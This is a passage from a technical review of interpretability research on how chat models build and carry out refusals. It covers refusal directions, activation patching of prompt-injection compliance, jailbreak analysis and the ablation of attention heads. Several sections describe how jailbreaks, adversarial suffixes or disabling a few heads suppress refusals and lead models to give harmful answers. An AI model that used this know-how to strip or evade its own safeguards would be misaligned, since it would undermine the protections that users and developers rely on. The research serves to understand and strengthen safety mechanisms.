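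The mismatch comes from the selection rules. For attention, Weng and colleagues chose the run of layers whose probes came closest to the best score. This run was in the middle layers, although attention's lead over MLP updates was greatest in earlier ones. For MLP blocks, they chose the first sustained run of positive refusal writing after the patched attention, even where later layers wrote more. This rule is also sensitive to the sample, since halving the number of prompt pairs moved Llama's restored layers from 14–18 to 22–23.

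One set of restored layers, chosen at random for Qwen3-8B, falls wholly within the final quarter (layers 32, 33 and 35). Restoring these layers blocked 30% of the effect, less than half as much as restoring layers 21 to 23. This is one random draw in one model, and the other six of the nine MLP blocks in the final quarter could still respond. The comparison also favours the middle layers, because resetting an MLP update at layer 21 changes the input to every later block, including those in the final quarter.

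Restoring three MLP updates in the middle of Qwen3-8B removed about two thirds of the patch's effect on the final output, even though nothing constrained the outputs of the last 12 MLP blocks. Much of what those late blocks contribute to refusal must therefore depend on what they receive from the middle of the network.

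## Which components build the refusal direction

The refusal direction is part of what late MLP blocks receive from the middle of the network. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that each of 13 chat models had a single direction in its residual stream that largely controlled whether it refused. When they added this direction during a harmless request, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

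Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that controlled refusals best with few side effects. They describe the result as an existence proof and warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Why the direction has no home layer

The direction they kept for each model comes from one layer, but that is only where they read it. The residual stream is a running sum, so the difference between its harmful and harmless averages is a running sum too:

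r(layer l) = sum of r_c over all blocks c before layer l

Here r_c is a block's average update on harmful prompts minus its average update on harmless ones. With layers numbered from 0, a direction read at layer 14 is the sum of 28 such differences. One block could contribute nearly all of it, or each could contribute a little. The embedding contributes nothing at the answer boundary because every prompt has the same template marker there.

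Adding a refusal direction halfway up the network causes a refusal only if later blocks respond to it or the output matrix maps it directly to refusal tokens. A direction taken from a very early layer lacks most of the updates that would build it, and one added at a very late layer has few blocks left to influence. The layer where a direction works best therefore depends on the blocks before and after it, and doesn't have to do anything special itself.

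Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what happens after the refusal direction enters the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They scored every connection between blocks from that layer upward and found that about 10% of them were enough to recover 85% of the direction's effect on the next word. The strongest connections led into MLP blocks, the output matrix and the attention values (what an attention head copies from other tokens). Almost none led into the queries and keys, which determine which tokens a head copies from. The direction therefore changes what later attention blocks copy much more than where they copy it from. Freezing every head's attention pattern reduced the direction's effect by only 8.83%.

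### Several directions with one effect

Later work found more than one direction behind refusals. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request. These included incomplete questions, questions that assumed the model was human, harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and requests involving hate speech or crime. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

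Adding any of the directions had much the same effect. Each one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The main exception was the direction from incomplete questions, which worked less well in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The wording of the refusals also varied by direction. The direction from questions about being human led the model to stress that it was not a person, while the one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

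Removing the directions revealed a larger difference. For most of the 11 directions, removing one alone eliminated fewer than a quarter of refusals, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated 70% to 87%, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or two.

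Different directions may have similar effects because they feed the same later blocks. Cheng and colleagues compared three vectors obtained by different methods at the same layer. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones containing infinitely many directions that can each control refusal. Mistaken refusals may be even more complex. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more dimensions to capture 80% of the variation among them than among refusals of harmful requests. Any account of how a model builds "the" refusal direction therefore explains only one of several directions.

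### Dividing the direction among blocks

Siu and colleagues (October 2026) studied how Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-Mini, Qwen3-4B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-3.2 build one such direction. In each model, they chose the layer whose direction, r*, had the most control over refusals. These were layers 13, 14, 19 and 17, respectively, all roughly halfway up the network. They then searched for the attention and MLP blocks before that layer that together accounted for the direction's effect.

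Because the updates add, each block has a well-defined share of the direction:

α = (r_c · r*) / |r*|²

The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and |r*|² is the dot product of r* with itself. If r* = (4, 2), then |r*|² = 16 + 4 = 20. Suppose that four blocks built it:

| Block | r_c | r_c · r* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | (3, 1) | 14 | 70% |
| MLP 1 | (2, −1) | 6 | 30% |
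| Attention 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 10% |
| MLP 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 | −10% |
| Sum | (4, 2) | 20 | 100% |

MLP 2 has a negative share because, on balance, it writes against the direction. If a search selected only attention 1 and MLP 2, they would rebuild 60% of r*. Like the direct contributions in the toy model, a block's share includes everything the block writes. MLP 1's 30% therefore counts as its own even if MLP 1 wrote it only in response to attention 1.

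Siu and colleagues selected blocks by their effect on behaviour, because a block's large share doesn't prove that refusals depend on it. They measured how much refusals fell when they cancelled the direction in only some blocks' outputs, and compared this with the drop when they removed it from the residual stream at the chosen layer. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

| Model | Attention blocks selected | MLP blocks selected | Selected, as share of upstream components | Effect reproduced by selected blocks | Effect of excluded blocks |
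|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

The selected blocks, 28% to 48% of the upstream components, reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect but rebuilt only 50% to 63% of the direction. Siu and colleagues attribute the rest to excluded blocks with small individual contributions. Part of the gap could also come from the measurements, since the paper takes the block differences at the last instruction token and r* at the last template token. The shares are guaranteed to sum to 100% only if both come from the same token.

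Attention blocks made the largest single contributions in all four models. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral, one early attention block, 7 to 10 layers below the chosen layer, contributed more than many of the blocks after it. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two of them, both in Qwen3-4B, were negative.

### Small shares, large effects

MLP blocks make up 32 of the 45 selected blocks, although attention blocks have the largest shares. Two of the MLP blocks have negative shares, but leaving either out of the selected set weakened the effect by around 10 percentage points.

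The two measurements differ because a share depends on the difference between a block's output on harmful and harmless prompts, whereas the behavioural test cancels everything the block writes along the direction. Suppose an MLP block writes 5 units along r* on harmful prompts and 6 on harmless ones, while an attention block writes 3 and −1. The MLP block's difference is −1 and the attention block's is 4, so attention ranks first by share. But cancelling their outputs on a harmful prompt removes 5 units of the MLP block's output and 3 of the attention block's.

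In these models, MLP blocks generally wrote towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention blocks also wrote towards refusal on harmful prompts, but wrote little, or against refusal, on harmless ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks supply a constant push towards refusal, which attention adjusts according to the request. If so, attention blocks explain most of why a model treats a request about a bomb differently from one about a cake, and the MLP blocks help bring the total to a level at which the model refuses.

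This would also help explain why blocks that rebuild about half of the direction can account for nearly all of its effect. A model either refuses or doesn't, so cancelling part of the signal can bring the signal below the threshold for refusing.

### What kind of redundancy the excluded blocks show

In Gemma and Phi, cancelling the excluded blocks' contributions had almost no effect. It had some effect in Mistral (17.8%) and more in Qwen (34.6%), although this took more than twice as many blocks. Siu and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Qwen encode refusal more redundantly, with a main set of blocks and a weaker signal spread across the rest.

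This result is better evidence that the signal is widely distributed than that the model has spare copies of it, so the word "redundantly" can mislead here. If the excluded blocks were only a backup, cancelling them would change nothing as long as the selected blocks still worked. Some refusals disappeared, so those refusals depended on the excluded blocks too. Some of the effect may have passed through the selected blocks, since cancelling an early update changes the input to every later block.

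Prakash and colleagues (2026), whose work Joad and colleagues describe, found clearer evidence for backups. They identified "hydra" features, which stay inactive until something suppresses earlier refusal features. Such backups would make single-block tests underestimate how much the blocks that normally produce refusal contribute to it.

The search could also have produced different sets, because two or more blocks were about equally dispensable at 55% to 73% of its steps. When Siu and colleagues broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 blocks appeared in every version of a model's set, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. They say that changing the search's cut-offs altered the outcome by about five percentage points at most, but their figures include drops of 13 to 20 points in three models under one looser cut-off. The 28% to 48% range therefore describes the sets that the search found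 to work, and shouldn't be read as the exact size of a refusal circuit.

### Why late MLP blocks rank first elsewhere

Attention contributes the largest share of the direction in all four of these models, and Reblitz-Richardson measured most of the refusal signal in OLMo-3-7B as coming from attention too. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* instead concludes that late MLP blocks write the refusal, and Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that those blocks drive harmful output. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies could rank different blocks and scored them on different measures.

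Siu and colleagues examined only the blocks before the chosen layer, which excluded roughly the upper half of each network. Their score measured each block's share of a direction in the middle of the network, not its effect on the final choice of word. A late MLP block that turns this direction into "Sorry" would therefore score zero.

Adding one block to the numerical example produces both rankings. Suppose each vector has a third entry, which the output matrix uses as the score for "Sorry". The first four blocks leave this entry at 0. A late MLP block then adds five times the first entry of r* to it, or 5 × 4 = 20. In a vocabulary readout, all 20 points come from the late MLP block, while attention 1's share of r* is still 70%. If attention 1's difference were missing and the other early blocks wrote the same as before, the first entry of r* would be 1 and the late block would add only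 5. Attention 1's total effect is therefore 15 of the 20 points, although it writes nothing directly towards "Sorry".

Kompella and Mahajan found evidence of such a late stage in Sarvam-30B. The length of the difference between generations that refused and generations that complied grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. A gradient-based estimate of total effects attributed +9.5 towards refusal to the last layer's MLPs, −8.9 to its attention block, and little to any other layer.

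In a test of the attention result, halving that block's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 1 of 35 harmless ones. So late attention can work strongly against refusal, and a study limited to the lower half of a network would miss this effect.

Two ways of scoring the same late blocks can give different results. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention looked almost irrelevant when scored by its direct contributions to the refusal words. In the gradient-based estimate, which includes effects through later blocks, an attention block at layer 40 opposed refusal (−10.2) as strongly as the MLPs at layer 47 promoted it (+10.2).

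Some studies examine only one kind of component, so they can't show whether attention or MLP blocks contribute more. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces the refusal direction back to attention heads but leaves out MLP blocks, because their nonlinear step makes exact tracing difficult. Siu and colleagues could include both because they measured what each block adds to the residual stream, which doesn't require tracing back through the block.

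### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

The two accounts fit together if attention in the lower half of the network brings in most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and later MLP blocks turn that difference into words. The restoration tests in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* support this sequence because resetting later MLP updates undid much of the effect of attention patches. Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Qwen 1.8B supports the first step. They examined the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. When a prompt ended in an adversarial suffix (text designed to prevent refusals), these heads shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix and wrote much less along the direction.

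Attention may have this role simply because it moves information between tokens in a transformer. Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, does this without attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a probe on part of its mixing block detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.95, on prompts whose surface wording barely indicated whether they were harmful. A refusal direction from a transformer also controlled refusals in this model after being rotated to fit its internal coordinates.

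The findings on how MLP blocks respond to harmless prompts are also compatible. Siu and colleagues found that MLP blocks before the middle mostly push towards refusal whatever the request, while *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found some late blocks that respond much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. MLP blocks may become more selective with depth, as they receive more of the information attention has gathered.

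If attention blocks supply the largest parts of a direction that controls refusals, Ganguli and Moraffah can't be right that attention has a neutral role. They patched one attention block at a time, so they could easily have missed this contribution.

The accounts also differ on whether the model has decided to refuse by the middle of the network. If r* represents that decision, late MLP blocks only turn it into the text of a refusal, but if r* represents harmfulness, those blocks may compute the decision. Siu and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because they computed r* by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

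The results from Joad and colleagues suggest that models decide to refuse earlier. Their directions came from around the middle of the network, and some came from harmless requests that were incomplete or impossible to answer. Adding these directions still made the models refuse, so the middle layers can carry a signal for declining a request that doesn't depend on harm. But the steering was strong enough to make the models refuse most harmless requests too, so it may not resemble the signal that produces an ordinary refusal.

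## Patching runs in which the model complied

Harmful compliance is easiest to explain by studying runs in which it happens. Most of the experiments described so far instead patched runs on harmless requests, or on harmful requests that the model was about to refuse. They can show what adds or removes a refusal, but they may miss failures that never appear in runs the model handles correctly.

Two studies from 2026 take a run in which the model did something it should have refused (the recipient) and patch in values from a run in which it refused (the donor). If a patch makes the model refuse, the value it replaced was necessary for the compliance, at least in that run and provided the patch didn't simply disrupt the model.

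### Prompt injection in five models

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions that conflict with its developer's. Each model played a customer service agent for a fictional company and was told to discuss only that company's products. A run counted as compliant if the model dropped this role to follow the injected instruction, and as resistant if it refused. Such compliance may be harmless, but the model still follows an instruction it should have refused.

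The five models were Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Qwen models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and complied with 28% of the injections. At each layer, Wen and colleagues averaged the last prompt token's residual stream over the resistant runs. They wrote this average into the same position in each compliant run and let the model reply. The flip rate is the share of compliant runs that became resistant. They also replaced the layer's attention update or its MLP update alone.

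| Layer patched in Qwen3-4B | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 3.6% | 7.1% | 15.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Attention update only | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| MLP update only | 1.2% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 10.7% | 17.9% |

In a sweep over more layers, the flip rate began to climb steeply at layer 19. In the other four models, patches also had little effect in roughly the first 40% of layers, and the best layer was between 63% and 91% of the way up.

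A probe could detect injections much earlier, separating them from ordinary queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model "knows early" and "acts late", but the probe and the patch test different things. The compliant and resistant runs all contain an injection, so detecting one doesn't show whether the model will obey it. At layer 1, the probe may also rely heavily on particular words. When Wen and colleagues changed the spelling of the injections, a detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of them, while one at layer 24 caught them all.

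### Whether any replacement would do

A patch can end compliance just by disrupting the computation that produces it. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, restored every refusal in one set of compliant runs by inserting an average state from harmful prompts. An average state from harmless prompts worked equally well, so the result does not show that information about harm caused the refusals.

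Wen and colleagues tested for this by sampling several replies to each prompt and using prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted. Every row of the table uses these same prompts, so differences between prompts can't explain the results.

| Vector written into the last token at layer 24 | Replies that resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Average of resistant runs | 93% |
| A resistant run with matched content | 87% |
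| Average of compliant runs | 54% |
| Random vector of matched length | 15% |

Only the vectors from resistant runs increased resistance. The random vector reduced it, so damage alone doesn't explain the effect at this layer. Up to layer 16, no replacement changed the rate by more than 9 percentage points.

The model computes the patched vector before choosing any word of the reply, so for a given prompt the vector is the same whether the reply complies or resists. When the same prompt can produce either kind of reply, the vector can set the probability of compliance, but the outcome depends on random sampling.

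The high flip rates above layer 24 are harder to interpret. At layers 28 to 32, patching in even the average of compliant runs began to produce resistance. On two public sets of injections with fairly uniform wording, the resistant average flipped 70% and 66% of runs at layer 24, compared with 13% and 32% for random vectors. At layer 36, random vectors flipped exactly as many runs as the resistant average on both sets. Much of the plateau in the last layers may therefore reflect disruption, so layer 24 is the best-supported point in the sweep.

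Part of the effect may also come from the patch hiding the injection rather than signalling resistance. In a test on disguised injections, patching layer 30 with the average from resistant runs on undisguised injections flipped 96.5% of compliant runs. Patching with an average from ordinary customer questions, which contained no injection, still flipped 42.1%.

When Wen and colleagues patched only the eight directions along which the compliant and resistant states varied most, rather than the full 2,560-dimensional vector, they still flipped 81.0% of runs. The strongest direction alone flipped 33.3%, so the signal in this model is compact but spans more than one direction.

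### Leverage and computation

A layer gives leverage over a behaviour if changing the state there changes what the model does, but it computes the behaviour only if its own blocks produce the signal responsible. A late layer can give leverage without computing the behaviour, because a patch near the top of the network also replaces what all the earlier layers computed.

The single-block patches in Qwen3-4B test whether layer 24 computes the refusal signal or mostly receives it from earlier layers. The state after this layer is the sum of the incoming stream and the layer's own attention and MLP updates. Replacing this whole state flipped 90.5% of compliant runs, but replacing either update alone flipped only 21.4%. Wen and colleagues infer that earlier layers had already built most of the signal in the incoming stream, and they describe layer 24 as "a *leverage point*, not a *computation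 site*".

*Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, stating that a module can matter under activation patching even if its own parameters don't implement the capability. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found a depth at which patching restored refusals in models that had lost them, and they warn against treating that depth as a fixed site.

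The inference about layer 24 is reasonable, but flip rates are a crude measure of how much each component contributes to a signal. Suppose a run becomes resistant once a patch moves some internal score by at least 10 points, and the incoming stream and the two updates contribute 4 points each. Replacing all three moves the score by 12 and flips the run, but replacing only one doesn't flip it. Each update would look unimportant although it supplies a third of the signal. Wen and colleagues didn't report replacing both updates together, or the incoming stream alone. Either result would help settle how much layer 24 adds.

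The test also can't show whether attention or MLP blocks built the signal in the incoming residual stream. Blocks in 23 earlier layers wrote to that stream, and patching them one at a time can miss a joint contribution, as it could in the mediation study.

The results offer little support for the claim that late MLP blocks drive harmful output. MLP patches flipped more runs than attention patches did at layers 28 and 36, but even the most effective single MLP patch left nearly four fifths of the compliant runs unchanged.

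### Why early patches of the last token fail

Patching only the last prompt token, as Wen and colleagues did, could be enough to produce the low flip rates before layer 19, even if the early layers affect the outcome. As in the toy model, replacing the last token's vector has no effect if attention later copies the original information from another token. In these prompts, the injected instruction sits at earlier positions. A patch at layer 10 doesn't change those positions, so the attention blocks in layers 11 to 36 can still read them.

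*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) shows how sharp this effect can be. Yan ran Llama-3-8B on two different three-digit additions and copied residual streams from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). A patch succeeded if the recipient run produced the donor's sum.

| Layers patched | Last token only | All tokens except the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
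| 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

A study that patched only the last token would have found nothing in the first half of the network, because the information needed for the answer was at other tokens there. Yan then switched off attention from a chosen layer upward. Accuracy fell to about zero when this started at layer 17, but stayed at 99.9% or more when it started at layer 18. By layer 18, attention had finished bringing the necessary information to the last token.

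According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), if patching the last token before the final layer fully restores the donor's answer, that token already holds all the relevant information, and no later layer brings in anything that overrides it. If the patch doesn't fully restore the answer, other tokens still matter, but the result doesn't show whether they hold only the raw words of the prompt or a nearly finished judgment about it.

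Signals spread over several tokens are especially easy to miss. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a group of mid-network effects that appeared when the experimenters patched all the tokens together, but not when they patched only the end token.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that refusal signals move to later tokens in deeper layers. The experiment used 40 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and patched states from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three neighbouring layers at a time. Patches at the harmful word could produce refusals from the shallow layers upward. Among the tokens after that word, the effect was strongest at those immediately following it, in the intermediate layers. At later tokens, the patches that worked were in deeper layers, and the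 effect at the last token was weaker than at its earlier peak. Because the patched runs used harmless prompts, the experiment shows where a refusal can start but doesn't explain why a model complied with a harmful prompt.

The sweep in Qwen3-4B therefore shows that by about layer 24, the last token contains enough of the relevant signal for a patch there to change most replies, whatever later attention blocks read from other tokens. How much of the judgment the model had already made at other tokens remains unknown.

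### Where single-token patches stop working

The flip rate fell when Wen and colleagues used injections with more varied wording from two other public collections. It again peaked at layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, where the resistant average flipped 12.2% of 90 compliant runs and a random vector flipped 1.1%. A poor match between donors and recipients doesn't explain the fall, because the donors came from the same two collections as the recipients, and donors from the customer service prompts did slightly better, at 18.9%.

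Patching the final layer flipped only 10.0% of these runs. At that depth the last token's vector directly determines the first word of the reply, so even control over the first word rarely changed the outcome. The low figure at layer 24 therefore reflects a limit of the whole method and doesn't suggest that the signal lay in another layer. The peak is slight, since 12.2% and 10.0% differ by two runs. The rise from 3.3% at layer 18 to 8.9% at layer 20 is better evidence for location, though it amounts to only five runs.

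Averaging over varied prompts may blur the difference between resisting and complying. For injections placed inside retrieved documents, patching in an average from resistant runs on the same kind of prompt produced a flip rate of 43.3% at the last layer, the same as a random vector. On a separate, smaller set of such prompts, an average from direct injections flipped 95.5% at layer 24. A weak result can therefore come from patching in an unsuitable average.

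Other settings pose a different problem, because the model may not settle the matter at the last prompt token at all:

- **Reasoning.** When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, the best patch flipped only 21% of compliant runs, at layer 31.
- **Mixture of experts.** In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for a random vector at the same layer.
- **Agents.** Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on tasks in which a model acts through tools over several steps. Patches at the end of the prompt, or at the token where the model committed to the unwanted action, never beat random vectors.

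When a model reasons in writing or works through a multi-step task, its response to the instruction can change at many later tokens, and a patch at one token doesn't patch the others. This fits the finding in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that attention patches changed few final replies once models had reasoned. The failure in the mixture-of-experts model is harder to explain. Wen and colleagues leave open whether routing tokens among experts spreads the computation out.

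### The fewest changes that restore a refusal

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) present LOCA, a method that searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse after a successful jailbreak. They searched every token of the user's request and of the template that follows it. The donor run uses the original harmful request, which the model refused, and the recipient run uses a jailbroken version, which it answered. Both runs ask for the same harmful thing, which removes the difference in topic that complicates comparing a request about a bomb with one about a cake.

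The original request and the jailbreak usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips vectors from the original request until the lengths match, then pairs the tokens in order. The template tokens after the request are the same in both runs, so they match one to one. Pairing the request tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of the refused request may carry a similar safety signal.

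LOCA changes one feature of one token at a time. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which Joad and colleagues also used. To choose among them, LOCA measures the mismatch between two sets of next-word probabilities, those of the refused run and those of the patched jailbreak. For each token and feature, it estimates

change in mismatch ≈ slope along the feature × (donor's value − recipient's value)

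The slope is how fast the mismatch changes as the feature's value rises. If the slope is −0.5 and the donor's value is 2 units higher, the patch should reduce the mismatch by about 1. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, setting that token's vector to the donor's value along the feature's direction and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. It then recalculates every estimate, because one change can alter the effect of another, and repeats this up to 20 times.

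| Model | Layer at which LOCA restored refusals | Relative depth | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 0.22 | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 of 26 | 0.38 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 of 62 | 0.58 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 10 |

Two earlier methods, which averaged their estimates over all tokens and chose every feature in advance, often failed even after 20 changes. LOCA performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed either its separate estimates for each token or its recalculation after each change.

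The tokens that LOCA selected changed with depth. At layer 3 of Llama, most of them belonged to the user's request. At layer 7 there was no strong preference, and at layer 15 LOCA tended to select the template tokens after the request. Most of the tokens selected at layer 15 were classed as punctuation, a category that includes all the template tokens, but some were punctuation marks inside the request. Gemma-2 followed a similar pattern. Both results agree with the movement Hu and colleagues traced from the words of the request to later positions.

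For one jailbreak, two changes at layer 11 of Llama were enough to make it refuse. The first strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at the template token that names the assistant. The second weakened a feature associated with requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. At layer 3, producing a refusal took five changes, and the result was harder to explain. The last change completed the switch to refusal even though it strengthened a feature that responds to harmless questions.

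That puzzling change points to a weakness of the search. LOCA selects whatever brings the next-word probabilities closer to those of the refused run, so its changes are enough to alter the first word but may not be the ones the jailbreak made. The first word is also an imperfect sign of refusal, since the refused and harmful replies opened with the same word in 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, and a model can begin with "I cannot" and then comply. Kumar and Ahuja judged complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks and found that LOCA still prevented more harmful answers than the two earlier methods. These comparisons show that LOCA chooses features well, but they don't test whether a harmless donor would also have ended the compliance, as one did in Kwon's experiment.

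### Why the two studies give different depths

Wen and colleagues found that patching had almost no effect in the first half of Qwen3-4B, while Kumar and Ahuja restored refusals less than a quarter of the way up Llama-3.1-8B. The main difference is which tokens they could patch. In the early layers, the relevant information is still largely at the tokens of the request. LOCA can change it there before attention carries it to later tokens, but a patch confined to the last token can't.

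Access to more tokens doesn't fully explain the layers at which LOCA succeeds, because it needed much later layers in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-8B. The limit of 20 changes also matters. If LOCA could replace every feature at every token, it would probably succeed at almost any layer, for the same reason that patching a whole layer reproduces the donor's output. With only 20 changes, it succeeds at layers where a few features at a few tokens capture enough of the difference between the two runs. Gemma-3 may represent that difference as early as Llama does but spread it over more tokens or features.

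The autoencoders may also contribute. Those for Llama were trained on chat conversations and examples of misaligned behaviour as well as general text, while those for the Gemma models were trained using only general text and the base models. If features capture harmful requests poorly, LOCA would need more changes and might not succeed until a later layer.

The two methods also differ in which activations they patch in and how they score the result. LOCA took activations from the refused version of each request and counted a matching first word as success. Wen and colleagues used one average for all prompts and judged the whole reply, which is a harder test. Their models were also resisting instructions that broke an assigned role rather than requests for dangerous help. One could measure how much of the gap in depth comes from the choice of token by patching the last token alone and then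 the request tokens, in the same compliant runs of one model and with the same score.

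## Ablation and pruning studies that point to early and middle layers

Patching one token misses whatever the model computes at the others. Ablation avoids this by disabling a component at every token, and pruning does the same to individual weights by setting them to zero. Most studies that use these methods to search for safety mechanisms point to the first half or the middle of the network, well before the late MLP blocks that stand out in vocabulary readouts.

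### What ablation can and can't detect

Activation patching tests only what differs between two prompts. Ablation, which uses no donor run, removes everything a component contributes, including work unrelated to harm, and shows whether the model depends on it.

Patching and ablation can give different results for the same block. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 5, and one MLP block adds 2 to the score whatever the request. A harmful prompt scores 6. Patching in the block's update from a harmless prompt changes nothing, because the update is the same. Ablating the block lowers the score to 4, and the model answers. The refusal therefore depends on the block even though the block doesn't detect harm. Siu and colleagues suspect that MLP blocks below the middle of the network make a constant contribution of this kind.

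Ablation can also break the model. A model that can no longer form sentences doesn't refuse, so if researchers only counted missing refusals, they would attribute safety to every component that language depends on. They therefore check whether the new replies are harmful, and some also test the damaged model on ordinary tasks. But gibberish scores as low on harmfulness as a refusal does, so a layer whose removal wrecks the output can look irrelevant to refusing.

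### Attention heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head by how much disabling it changed the model's next-word probabilities on a harmful request. A head could also score highly if disabling it merely disrupted the output, so the model's replies with the head disabled are the more important test. In Llama-2-7b-chat, disabling the top-scoring head for each request, which holds 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the share of harmful requests answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, which has the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

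They also chose heads for whole datasets instead of single requests. Disabling three heads in Llama 2 brought the share to about 0.72. Disabling more lowered it again, partly because the model began to write nonsense. Performance on five reading and reasoning tasks fell slightly, and usually stayed above that of models compressed with two standard pruning methods. When they disabled each of the 1,024 heads one at a time, most made almost no difference, and the most influential one was in layer 2.

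The effect of disabling a head depended heavily on the method. One method made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it still wrote a vector but could no longer pick out particular words. The other shrank the head's output to almost nothing. For heads chosen across a dataset, equalizing attention raised the share of harmful answers by 0.58 to 0.72, while shrinking the output raised it by at most 0.03.

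Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads mainly extract features that signal harm in a request. But if a model still refuses when these heads write almost nothing, it doesn't need what they extract. Heads with even attention may disrupt refusal by adding a misleading average to the residual stream, which later layers then use. The comparison isn't exact, because the two ablations used different sets of heads that barely overlapped. It does fit Arditi and Obeso's finding that, in the same model, ablating six heads that could trigger a refusal didn't prevent one.

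Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of its base model, changing nothing else, and the chat model stayed nearly as safe. The attention that refusals rely on therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining rather than safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* similarly found that post-training strengthened the refusal signal that MLP blocks write, but did not make harmfulness systematically easier to read.

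Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, also found safety concentrated in a minority of heads, but in higher layers. They tested two Llama and two Qwen chat models on 50 harmful prompts, and ranked heads by how much each added along the refusal direction at the last token. Disabling a moderate number of top-ranked heads substantially increased the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful. With 50 heads disabled, Llama 3 gave detailed harmful answers to requests it had refused before.

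Disabling more heads reduced general ability. At around 200 disabled heads, replies became very short or incoherent. The share of one Qwen model's replies that expressed uncertainty about what the user meant rose from 4% with 100 heads disabled to 46% with 200. Those replies count as harmless, but they reflect confusion rather than improved safety.

In Llama 2, the top-ranked heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, and some heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked highly for every prompt. The two studies can disagree about this model because they measured different things. A head in layer 2 that gathers words for later layers to interpret may write almost nothing along the refusal direction, so Huang and colleagues' ranking would miss it. Their score also ignores sign, so a head writing strongly against refusal ranks as high as one writing equally strongly for it.

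### Whole layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) places the safety mechanism in a few adjacent middle layers, which it describes as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Its initial evidence is how vectors for different requests vary from layer to layer. Like a probe, this shows where the model distinguishes the requests, but the refusal may be computed elsewhere.

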